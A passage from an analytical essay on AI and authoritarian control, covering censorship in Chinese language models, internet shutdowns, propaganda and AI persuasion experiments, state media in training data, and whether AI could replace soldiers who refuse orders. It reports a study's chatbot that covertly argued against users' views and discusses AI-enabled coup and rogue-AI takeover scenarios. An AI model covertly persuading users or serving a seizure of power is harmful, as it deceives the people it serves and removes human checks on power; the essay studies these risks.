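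A current language model can easily make that distinction, so the finding that software is bad at censorship doesn't apply to advanced AI, or even to the AI of 2026. Law describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, now use AI to scan text, images and video in real time and block some of it before anyone else sees it. Human reviewers still decide unclear cases. Law adds that nobody knows whether AI has significantly reduced the overall cost of keeping order.

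The Chinese government also makes AI companies censor their own chatbots. Its 2023 rules require them to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and to register a service before launching it to the public. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had been registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

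In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them about events that censors had suppressed on social media. CEIAS reports that Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 percent of the time and Western models at most 3 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and sometimes inaccurate. The gap between Chinese and Western models narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the cause was censorship and not just weaker technology. Pan told Truex that the models' behaviour changed clearly after the rules came out. Some of the nine models are several years old, so the percentages may not describe the latest ones.

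Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models requests that differed only in whether the activity took place in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when it took place in China, which can't be explained by general caution about politics alone. In another experiment, these models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Human censors' deletions in 2011 followed a similar pattern.

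The models were less selective, however. They could tell criticism from organising, but still refused some criticism unrelated to organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company risks punishment if its model answers too freely, but has little reason to preserve the criticism that leaders find useful. If they are right, replacing human censors with models could worsen a ruler's information problem. The effect might be small, because a company can record what users ask even when the model refuses to answer.

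Chinese censorship can affect foreign models too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A likely reason is that the Chinese text used to train these models includes state-controlled media. If so, a government can influence a model by controlling what people publish in its language, even if it has no power over the company that makes the model.

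### Internet shutdowns

When filtering isn't enough, a government can cut off internet access. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries in 2023. They ranged in extent from a single district to a whole country.

A state needs the cooperation of very few people to shut down the internet if the country's traffic passes through a few companies. In 2011, Syria's internet access depended mainly on one state-owned provider. Iran has a much more developed network, but its international traffic still went through two organisations. The political scientist Anita Gohdes gives these examples in a 2024 brief for the Mary Center in Copenhagen and recommends that countries have more independent providers.

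*Repression in the Digital Age* (Gohdes, 2024) studies how governments combine control of the network with violence by comparing records of killings by the Syrian government between 2011 and 2015 with internet access in each place. The government tended to cut connections when it launched large offensives against the opposition. Its violence was more targeted where it left the internet on and monitored it, and more often indiscriminate where it slowed or cut access. Online surveillance mattered less in areas where the government had people on the ground to gather intelligence.

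These are correlations, and heavy fighting could lead to both a shutdown and indiscriminate killing. But a shutdown makes killings harder to document, so the true association may be stronger than the recorded one. Iran cut off internet access in most of the country for about a week in November 2019 while its security forces suppressed mass protests, and did so again in January 2026. Gohdes argues that the 2019 shutdown helped to hide the violence. She also found that national outages worldwide were associated with more state repression.

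The Syrian evidence also suggests that cutting the internet has a drawback for the ruler, because when opponents can't communicate online, the government can't read what they write. Gohdes suggests that governments keep shutdowns short partly to avoid this loss of information, and a shutdown also damages the economy.

AI would change little about how a shutdown works, since a few engineers can already carry one out. But it might make rulers want shutdowns less often. A government that used AI to monitor every conversation would lose more information by switching the network off, and it might be able to block only the messages it feared.

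Russia has been moving towards more selective control without relying on advanced AI. It blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025. The next month it began requiring new phones to come with Max, a state-backed domestic messaging app. It also published a "white list" of approved services that would keep working during mobile internet shutdowns, which officials said were necessary to defend against Ukrainian drones. People who can still pay, order a taxi and read government websites have less reason to complain about a shutdown or find a way around it. The list also gives them a reason to move to services that the state can control.

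### Would control of AI models be a stronger chokepoint?

Roberts told Truex that people's reliance on a few AI models resembles their earlier reliance on a few television channels. A ruler who controls those models has fewer companies to supervise than Chinese censors did in 2011, when they had to cover well over a thousand websites.

Censorship by a model is also harder to detect. King and colleagues could count deleted posts because they had saved copies, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's refusal, and even the user may not notice if a fluent answer leaves something out. Chen and Yang's experiment suggests that such omissions would work well, because people rarely search for news they don't know they are missing. Today's Chinese models often refuse openly, which may send some users elsewhere, but better models could probably censor more subtly.

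Liu and colleagues point out that a model can also refuse to help with tasks that platforms never controlled, such as drafting a petition or translating an article. As people rely on AI for more of their work, such refusals would hinder them more.

Controlling models has a serious weakness as a way to prevent protest, however, because censoring a chatbot's answers does not stop people from messaging each other. The ruler would still have to control platforms and messaging apps, unless people came to read their messages and news mainly through an AI assistant that could filter both.

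Users can also escape a controlled model if they can run another one. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Pan told Truex that people can retrain these models to remove some of their political limits. Some censorship also happens outside the weights. When *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's online service on 646 sensitive topics, the service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A filter in the online service doesn't affect someone who runs a downloaded copy. However, Liu and colleagues found the special sensitivity to China in open-weight models, so downloaded copies probably keep some of the limits. But they also found that the strictest models were not the hardest to trick.

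A downloaded model can describe the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 if its training data covered it, but not a protest that happened this morning, unless it has access to uncensored news. Most people would probably not bother to install one, just as most of the students in Chen and Yang's study did not bother to read foreign news.

Controlling the main models would therefore probably give a ruler more power over what ordinary people know than controlling platforms did, but it would do less to stop determined opponents from organising. It could become more effective than platform control at both if the government also banned open models, blocked foreign ones and made AI assistants the normal way to communicate. China has so far allowed its companies to release open models. Autocracies that can't build their own models would depend on someone else's. Pan warned that China could decide to keep its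 models for domestic use, and that American companies could cut off access to theirs.

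## Propaganda and platform manipulation

Governments that restrict what people can read usually also publish propaganda. They can use it to change what people believe, to distract them without changing their beliefs, or to signal strength, and each aim calls for different evidence. Propaganda that signals strength can affect even people who don't believe it, because a government that can make every newspaper and school repeat a slogan can probably also suppress a protest.

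The political scientist Haifeng Huang found signs of this last effect when he surveyed Chinese university students for *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). Students who knew more of the state's propaganda were not more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it could keep control and less willing to take part in dissent. The survey can't rule out that cautious students paid more attention in political education classes. Still, the result fits Kuran's theory, since people who expect others to stay at home have a reason to do the same.

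### China's paid posters

Journalists and activists long believed that the Chinese government employed as many as 2 million people to argue for it online. In 2014, a blogger leaked the emails of the internet propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province, which provided a way to check. The emails included reports in which government workers listed the posts they had written. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) used the emails to identify nearly 44,000 posts from 2013 and 2014.

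About 80 percent of the posts praised China, its revolutionary heroes or other symbols of the regime. Almost none argued with critics or discussed controversial issues. Many came in bursts, including one after deadly riots in Xinjiang in the summer of 2013. King and colleagues concluded that the government wanted to change the subject, especially when people might otherwise act together. Chinese censors followed a similar logic when they deleted posts about protests but left much criticism online.

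The researchers scaled up from Zhanggong to estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide. The figure is rough because other districts may have worked differently. More than half of these posts appeared on government websites. On commercial sites, they estimated that about one post in 178 was fabricated, so someone who read 100 posts at random would probably see none. This suggests that the posts could distract many people only if the government concentrated them at particular times and places, which it did.

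The study is strong evidence about what officials wrote and when, but it did not measure whether bursts of patriotic posts made readers lose interest in a riot. The government's continued funding is weak evidence that the programme succeeded, because the officials who ran it had their own reasons to report success.

Flooding of this kind depends on readers having limited attention. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 posts on a platform are about a protest. Someone who reads 100 posts at random will see about ten protest posts. If the government adds 90,000 posts about something else, the reader will see about one.

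AI makes those posts very cheap to write. At 30 words each, 448 million posts come to about 13 billion words, which would cost about $134,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million words. But platforms don't show posts at random, and most of the 90,000 posts would disappear from view if nobody responded to them. The government would also have to fake the responses or control how the platform ranks posts.

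AI may be less useful for signalling strength. Thousands of officials repeating a slogan shows that the government can make thousands of people do what it wants, while software repeating it shows only that the government has the software. AI-generated praise could still mislead people who mistake it for the work of real supporters, but they will make this mistake less often once they know how easy it is to produce.

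### Reach and changed opinions

Reports on foreign influence operations often give a post's reach, meaning the number of people who may have seen it. Facebook, for example, estimated that up to 126 million Americans might have seen posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts around the 2016 presidential election.

For a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and identified the Russian posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They could have missed a small effect, and they did not study other platforms or the emails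 that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

Russian television had more influence in Ukraine. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas compared places in Ukraine that could receive Russian analogue television with similar places that could not. Pro-Russian parties and candidates did substantially better in the 2014 elections in the places with reception. The broadcasts mainly persuaded viewers who already leaned towards Russia, and to some extent put off those who leaned towards the West. Viewers had chosen to watch the channels, often for hours, whereas most Twitter users barely noticed the fake accounts.

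A state can also reach people through outlets it doesn't own. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* traces how quotations spread between news outlets. When another Russian outlet used a quotation that a state-controlled outlet had already used, the state-controlled outlet was the cause about 24 percent of the time. The figure was about the same for Echo of Moscow, a radio station known for its independence. This finding is again about reach, not about what listeners thought of the quotations.

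Foreign operations that use AI have not done noticeably better. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) discusses OpenAI's reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran. None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These reports cover only the operations OpenAI caught, and the first dates from 2024, so they are weak evidence about what a skilled operator could do with current models.

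### Disinformation against rival elites

Yoo and Moon studied online disinformation as a defence against rival elites rather than against the public. Using data on 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014, they found that leaders were more likely to stay in power where the regime used digital disinformation more actively.

Disinformation may help a leader justify purges, silence rivals and deter them from mobilising supporters. For instance, a leader who wants to dismiss a popular general could first spread a story that the general takes bribes. Even if most of the country does not believe the story, it could make other officers doubt that anyone would defend the general, which would give each of them less reason to do so. In Svolik's terms, the leader would have weakened his allies' ability to threaten him together.

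The correlation does not establish this explanation. Well-organised regimes may produce more disinformation and also last longer for other reasons. Even if disinformation does prolong a leader's rule, it could do so by discouraging the public rather than by affecting rival elites. The data also end in 2014, before deepfakes and language models. AI could help leaders and their rivals fabricate recordings of each other.

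### Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether AI is more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, without being told whether their partner was human.

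The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points more. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with AI raised it by 21 pence.

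The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false. A propagandist could therefore get much of the AI's persuasive advantage without having a good case.

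When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. A ruler who relied on this kind of persuasion would probably have to repeat it.

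Participants in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes talking about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

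Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users to have such conversations. If people rarely asked the covert chatbot about economic policy, it also had few chances to persuade them. A chatbot that raised the subject itself would have more chances, but users might notice or stop using it.

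The two results allow a rough comparison. If 5 percent of a population agreed to an open conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.05 × 21 = 1.05 points, about as much as if everyone used the covert chatbot. Tadepalli reports that 1.7 percent of the voters whom one campaign contacted with AI text messages during the 2026 American midterm elections responded at all. If the same share of a population agreed to an open conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.4 points.

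He also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated political advertising in those elections, yet did worse than the polls had predicted. AI advertising therefore did not guarantee victory, but many other things affect an election, and advertising differs from conversation. The low response rate is the more useful finding because it measures how often people respond, a step that the laboratory experiments skip.

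It is still unclear how well this applies to protest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on both political opinion and behaviour, but rulers usually want to keep people from acting. Truex asked Pan and Roberts whether a government could send each citizen the message most likely to keep that person away from a protest. Pan thought such targeting was coming but didn't know whether it would work. Roberts said targeted messages had not shown large effects so far, though they might matter for a few important people.

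### Is attention the scarce resource?

In the interview with Truex, Pan doubted that laboratory results on persuasion would carry over to elections, where many parties use the same tools to compete for voters' limited attention. An estimate of campaign costs supports her. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites a calculation that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 with traditional methods. The total falls by only a quarter to a half, even though AI makes the conversation itself almost free.

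Pan's objection is stronger against propaganda meant to persuade than against propaganda meant to distract. If attention is scarce, a government can hide news of a protest by filling people's feeds with other things, even if they believe none of it. Her point about competition also applies less well to autocracies, where the government can ban opposition parties, block foreign media and order platforms to promote its own posts.

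Pan and Roberts described people relying on a few AI models. That reliance could get around the attention problem, because users bring their questions to the models. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that, in persuasion, even if everyone has equal access to the best AI, the companies that build it can decide which positions people can use it to argue for.

This reply is plausible, but the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is evidence against its strongest form. The users had already given the chatbot their attention, and its covert arguments still had little effect. However, they came with an opinion on the policy and could read about it elsewhere. A government that controlled all the main models could also leave out facts. Chen and Yang's students changed their views, which suggests that regular access to facts can matter more than occasional arguments. Nobody has run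 a comparable experiment in a country where every available chatbot follows the same official line.

### State media in training data

State media in training data may explain why some Western models give friendlier answers about Beijing in Chinese than in English. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in six studies, most of them about China. The researchers compared an open collection of web text with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of the collection, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24 percent.

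The researchers then trained an open model on some of the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The experiment supports a causal link between state media and a small model's answers, but it can't show how much state media affects commercial models, because companies keep their training methods secret.

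For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence, such as differences between answers in Chinese and English. Human judges found GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Real differences of opinion between speakers of different languages could explain part of this correlation.

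The problem may be worse for languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and estimates that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of the web text in Uyghur. Censorship has also removed many of the texts that might have balanced the influence of state media on an AI model's Uyghur-language answers about Xinjiang.

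Developers can filter such material out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed Russian state propaganda, which they believed nobody had done before. But blocking state media websites would not be enough. In the Chinese data, only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text.

Waight and colleagues think that the influence so far has been mostly unintentional but that governments now have a reason to seek it. Roberts told Truex that Russia had already put large numbers of websites online so that developers would collect them. She added that paid posters may still matter because their posts become training data. Governments therefore have a reason to publish text even if no human reads it, which further weakens the attention objection. None of these studies measured whether the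 models' answers changed users' opinions, and the covert chatbot's small effect is a reason not to assume they did.

### How much of the threat model needs mass persuasion?

Most of the threat model would still hold if AI never became good at changing the opinions of a whole population, because none of its six premises requires that ability. A leader who can clear the streets with robots doesn't need the protesters to agree with him, and a company that secretly builds an army doesn't need public support. The poor record of influence operations is therefore little reason to think an AI-enabled coup is less likely.

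Mass persuasion matters more for leaders who win elections and then dismantle the checks on their power. It also matters for what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, though confusion and distraction could prevent people from acting together without giving them new beliefs. Amodei's scenario, in which AI companions would shape a person's opinions over years, depends on persuasion most directly. The experiments can't test this scenario, because the longest treatment lasted eight weeks and involved no close relationship between user and chatbot.

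Someone who wants to seize power may gain more from persuading a small number of powerful people. In Hadshar's story about Apex AI, the company gets its way because the president and his officials trust its models' advice. Officials who consult an AI adviser all day already give it their attention, and they might believe a false forecast on a technical question even if they would reject an argument against their political views. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, concludes that AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't yet extend to the real world, but that its persuasive abilities are surprisingly hard to measure. The existing experiments paid members of the public to discuss policies or donations, so they provide little evidence about how a minister would respond to an adviser that had been right for years.

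## Soldiers and police who may refuse orders

If surveillance, censorship and propaganda fail to keep crowds off the streets, a ruler has to order someone to disperse them. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats new powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Shirking, open refusal and defection harm a ruler in different ways. Police who shirk may arrive late or patrol an empty street, and their commander may never notice. When police openly refuse an order, other units can hear about it. A unit that defects takes its weapons to the other side. AI could help the ruler detect shirking, since software can track patrol cars and officers' phones as easily as it tracks dissidents. It helps less with open refusal, because the ruler already knows which unit is refusing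 and needs someone else to make it obey.

If Lian is right, better surveillance can't free a ruler from depending on soldiers and police, but machines that did the enforcing might. How much difference such machines would make depends on how often soldiers and police have refused orders, and why.

### Tunisia, Egypt, Bangladesh, Nepal and Syria

Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, ran one of the world's strictest systems of internet censorship. As protests spread in early January 2011, someone with access to the country's internet providers, almost certainly the government, inserted code into login pages to steal Facebook passwords. The police did most of the killing. A UN mission counted 219 deaths, and a Tunisian commission counted 338. Ben Ali had kept the army small and poor compared with the police, so its officers owed him little. Nobody has produced firm evidence that the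 army chief, Rachid Ammar, was ordered to shoot protesters, though according to a popular story he refused such an order. On 14 January, Samir Tarhouni, who led the police's anti-terrorism unit, detained several of the president's relatives at Tunis airport on his own initiative. Ben Ali left the country the same day.

In Egypt, Hosni Mubarak's government cut off almost all internet access on 28 January 2011 and restored it five days later. Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) argues that the shutdown helped the protests spread, because people who couldn't follow events online went out and gathered in more places. The police fought the crowds on 28 January, lost and withdrew. The army moved in, but on 31 January it announced that it would not use force against the protesters. It took over from Mubarak on 11 February. An official commission counted at least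 846 deaths.

The Egyptian generals had their own reasons to hold back in 2011. They controlled a large business empire, and they disliked the prospect that Mubarak's son Gamal, whose allies were private businessmen, would succeed him. They could abandon the president and keep their own position. In August 2013, when the generals held power, the army backed police who shot into a protest camp in Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya Square and killed between about 600 and more than 1,000 people in a day. It is therefore unlikely that the army held back in 2011 because of a firm objection to killing civilians.

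Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh had a national monitoring centre that intercepted calls and messages. In July 2024, as student protests about quotas for public jobs grew into a revolt, the government shut down mobile internet and then broadband for several days. Police, paramilitaries and supporters of the ruling party shot at the crowds. The next government listed 834 deaths, while the UN human rights office estimated up to 1,400.

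Bangladesh's army at first enforced a curfew. On 4 August 2024, according to Reuters, the army chief and his generals decided that soldiers would not shoot civilians to enforce the curfew, and Hasina fled to India the next day. Junior officers had become uneasy about the killings. The army also earns money and prestige from UN peacekeeping, and Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, later said the UN had warned the army that it could lose this role if it joined in the repression.

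Nepal was not an autocracy, but its government also tried digital control, blocking 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025. Young people protested on 8 September, and police killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the ban overnight, but on 9 September crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. Counts of the total deaths in the unrest range from 72 to 77. Soldiers did little to protect the parliament building and took control of the streets only on the evening of 9 September. The army did not owe its position to Oli and had little reason to shoot people to keep him in office.

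The leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh fell when their armies would not continue the crackdown in which police had shot at protesters. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) credits the leaders' fall to young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts. Phones helped to bring out the crowds, but they did not stop the police from shooting.

Syria differs from the other cases because Bashar al-Assad fell to an armed offensive. His forces had obeyed him through thirteen years of a war that killed about 500,000 to more than 600,000 people, and his intelligence services watched the army as well as the population. Rebels attacked on 27 November 2024 and entered Damascus on 8 December. Many conscripts had served for years on pay that barely fed them, and Assad offered a 50 percent raise only four days before he fell. Soldiers had little reason to expect help, because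 Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. The rebels promised safety to soldiers who surrendered, and many took off their uniforms and went home. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted only about 900 deaths in the offensive. Assad's soldiers probably gave up because they no longer expected to win, rather than because they had become more humane since 2011.

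### Iran in January 2026

Iran's government had AI cameras as well as older tools of repression, and its forces obeyed orders. Protests over prices and a collapsing currency began on 28 December 2025 and reached all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, the government shut down the internet, mobile networks and landlines together. According to the *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, 2026), violence escalated soon afterwards, and the shutdown hid this from people elsewhere in the country. The government also reportedly used military jamming equipment against Starlink, a satellite internet service that could have kept some protesters connected (RSIS, 2026).

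On 9 January, Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses told the UN mission they saw the forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds. One source said a hospital in Isfahan had to remove the eyes of some 450 protesters. On 21 January, DW reported, a deputy interior minister said there was still no date for fully restoring the internet. Severe restrictions lasted until late May.

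The highest estimates of the death toll are about ten times the lowest. The government announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces and 690 people it called rioters. A human rights organisation that the UN mission considers credible estimated over 7,000. *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, a bulletin on conditions in Iran, gives a range of roughly 12,000 to 20,000 by mid-January, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. The UN mission, which Iran has never let into the country, concluded in September 2026 that security forces had killed people on a massive scale in every province, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). At least several thousand people died, but the evidence doesn't set an upper limit.

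Iran has several armed forces, partly in case soldiers refuse orders. RAND's *Protests in Iran* (2026) distinguishes the regular army from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a parallel force built to be loyal to the regime, and from the Basij, a loyal militia that deals with domestic unrest. The Guard, the Basij and special police units did most of the suppression of protests in January. The regime also reportedly brought in militiamen from Iraq, who had no ties to Iranian protesters. In January, RAND's experts had seen no sign of a split between these forces.

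A regular soldier who sympathised with the protesters still had good reasons to wait. An analysis on Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, pointed out that he would have to believe both that the army could defeat the Guard and that he would survive the fall of the Islamic Republic. The Jerusalem Post reported that Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, had claimed that 50,000 military and security personnel had declared their loyalty to him. Nobody has verified this, and even 50,000 would be only about 6 percent of an internal security apparatus of 800,000 to 900,000 people. Secretly promising loyalty is also much less risky than being the first to act on it.

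The forces stayed together even after American and Israeli airstrikes, which began on 28 February, killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. But discontent continued after the killings in January. Students were protesting again by 21 February, and another wave began on 17 November.

### What makes soldiers defect

Research by Max Margulies, covering more than 36,000 protest events around the world between 1997 and 2015, found no difference in how often conscript and volunteer armies used violence against protesters. Conscript armies were more likely to deploy, and any army that did deploy was quite likely to use violence. Margulies and Emily Stranger describe this research in Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026). They dispute the conclusion many scholars drew from the Arab uprisings, that conscripts were more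 likely than volunteers to side with protesters because their own friends and relatives might be in the crowd.

One explanation is that conscription is rarely universal. Governments can exempt groups they distrust or keep them away from combat roles and command. They can also leave the regular army in its barracks and use a force picked for loyalty.

These findings do not measure refusal directly. Rulers who doubt their armies will avoid using them, as Iran's government seems to have done, so the armies that face protesters are disproportionately the ones that rulers trust. But if rulers generally thought conscripts unreliable, they would probably send out conscript armies less often than volunteer ones, and Margulies found that they send them out more often.

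Whether soldiers defect also depends on how a ruler secures their loyalty. *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (McLauchlin 2010) compares rewarding and punishing individual soldiers with favouring one ethnic group. Individual rewards and punishments work while the regime looks strong. Once it seems likely to fall, soldiers stop expecting either, and defection can spread through the whole army. Ethnic favouritism gives members of the favoured group a reason to fear the regime's fall, but it alienates everyone else. This fits Syria after 2011, when many Sunni conscripts deserted while units dominated by Assad's Alawite minority fought on. It fits the regime's fall in 2024 less well, because Alawite soldiers gave up too.

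In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (2018), Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu treat repression during a crisis as a coordination problem among the people who carry it out. A policeman may go to prison if he shoots and the ruler falls, or if he refuses and the ruler survives. Each wants to be on the winning side, but which side wins depends on what the others do. Like Kuran's citizens, soldiers may all go on obeying an order that most of them would rather refuse. A shutdown that includes phones could help keep them obeying by stopping news of refusals from spreading, though nobody has established that Iran's shutdown did this.

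### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose that clearing a capital takes 50 units, that every one of them must comply, and that each complies with a probability of 0.95 whatever the others do. The chance that all of them comply is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

Suppose a ruler needs 50 units to all obey an order, and each unit independently obeys with a probability of 0.95. The ruler succeeds only about 8 percent of the time. If 50 copies of one AI model do the same work, and the model also complies with a probability of 0.95, the ruler succeeds 95 percent of the time, because the copies have the same training and so comply or refuse together.

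Most of this difference comes from the assumption that the ruler needs every unit. If 45 of the 50 are enough, the human units succeed 96 percent of the time, slightly more often than the copies. Rulers often have units to spare. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, who commanded a Chinese army group near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the troops went anyway.

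The assumption that units decide independently is also wrong, because soldiers watch each other. Suppose that every unit gives up once three have openly refused. There is a 46 percent chance that at least three of the 50 refuse on their own and the whole force collapses, even though it could easily have managed without those three. Soldiers' influence on each other can also help the ruler. The first unit to shoot may convince the others that the regime will survive, and a ruler can station his most loyal troops behind the ones he doubts.

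The copies might not act in unison either, since each would receive different images and orders. The ruler's bigger advantage is that he could test the model on thousands of simulated crowds, then retrain or replace it if it refused. He has no comparable way to find out what a lieutenant will do. But when a model does refuse, he loses all 50 units at once and has no loyal units to send instead. Developers who train military AI to refuse unlawful orders would be trying to cause this collective refusal, a problem that Davidson (2026) explores in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*.

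### Could machines do the soldiers' work?

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers* lists automated violence as the last of five ways AI could strengthen autocrats. Davidson and colleagues also base some of their coup scenarios on military AI. No state yet has machines that could put down an uprising without soldiers or police.

Militaries have used some autonomous weapons for decades, mostly against other weapons. The Phalanx gun on warships can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radars and dives into them. In Ukraine, some attack drones can follow a target, usually one the pilot has already chosen, after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Machines for use against crowds have usually had a human operator. In 2022, for example, the Israeli army installed a turret in Hebron that could fire stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets and that a soldier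 aimed remotely with the help of software. There is no public record of a government using weapons that select their own human targets against a protest.

Drones also need people on the ground. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, notes that most of the "AI-enabled" drones in use today have human pilots. Somebody has to switch on a small drone, and a crew has to load a large attack drone onto a catapult. Aircraft that stay up longer need far more support. The US Air Force has needed well over a hundred people, including mechanics and intelligence analysts, to keep one patrol of Reaper drones going around the clock.

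Steckler, who once commanded a company in the US Army, argues against the idea that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by force. Such an AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own or get the armed forces to stand down. The American military has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is under guard, offline and operated by people. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of this equipment, including helicopters and drones, and thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

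He also expects the military to be slow to hand its work over to AI. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He accepts that each obstacle could be overcome, but thinks that having to overcome all of them makes a takeover unlikely.

Much of this is less reassuring when the threat is a ruler. A president doesn't have to seize weapons, because the army already takes his orders, and he can buy obedient machines openly over several years. Slow military procurement would still delay him, but he could avoid some of the delay by creating a new force instead of reforming the old one. Iran's revolutionaries did this in 1979, when they set up the Revolutionary Guard alongside an army they didn't trust. A ruler also needs much less force than a rogue AI would, because holding one capital against unarmed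 crowds is far easier than defeating the American military.

The ruler also would not have to replace everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controlling a capital takes 1,000 armed drones, each with a crew of five, for a total of 5,000 people. If better software lets one crew operate ten drones, the ruler needs only 500 people. He could recruit that many from a single clan and pay them extravagantly. In the calculation about refusal, reducing the number of indispensable units from 50 to five raises the chance that all of them comply from 8 percent to 77 percent. Partial automation could therefore remove much of the protection that refusal gives citizens, long before any state had an army without people. However, each of the remaining 500 people would be more dangerous to the ruler if they turned against him.

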